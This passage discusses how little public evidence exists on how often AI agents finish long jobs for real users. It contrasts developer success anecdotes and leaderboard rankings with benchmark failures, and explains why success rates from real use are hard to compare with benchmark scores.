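There is little public evidence about how often agents finish long jobs for real users. Developers mostly publish examples of success. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes large software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have done, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the model wrote in 30 hours. These examples show that an agent can sometimes complete a job with a huge number of dependent steps, but readers can't calculate a completion rate from them because the announcement doesn't include the number of similar jobs that failed.

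Agent Arena ranks models using millions of long tasks from real use, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. Claude Fable 5 ranked first there but passed none of the tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. A model can be better than its competitors on everyday work and still fail the hardest professional tasks. A ranking also doesn't show how often an agent will finish users' work.

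The data from inside AI companies, described earlier, are less encouraging than the anecdotes because OpenAI's models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

Even a complete set of success rates from real use would be hard to compare with benchmark scores. People learn which jobs an agent does well and stop giving it the others, which raises its success rate without any change in ability. They also correct the agent as it works, whereas most benchmark agents work alone. A fair comparison would need a record of every job users gave the agent, including those they abandoned, and of how often they had to step in.
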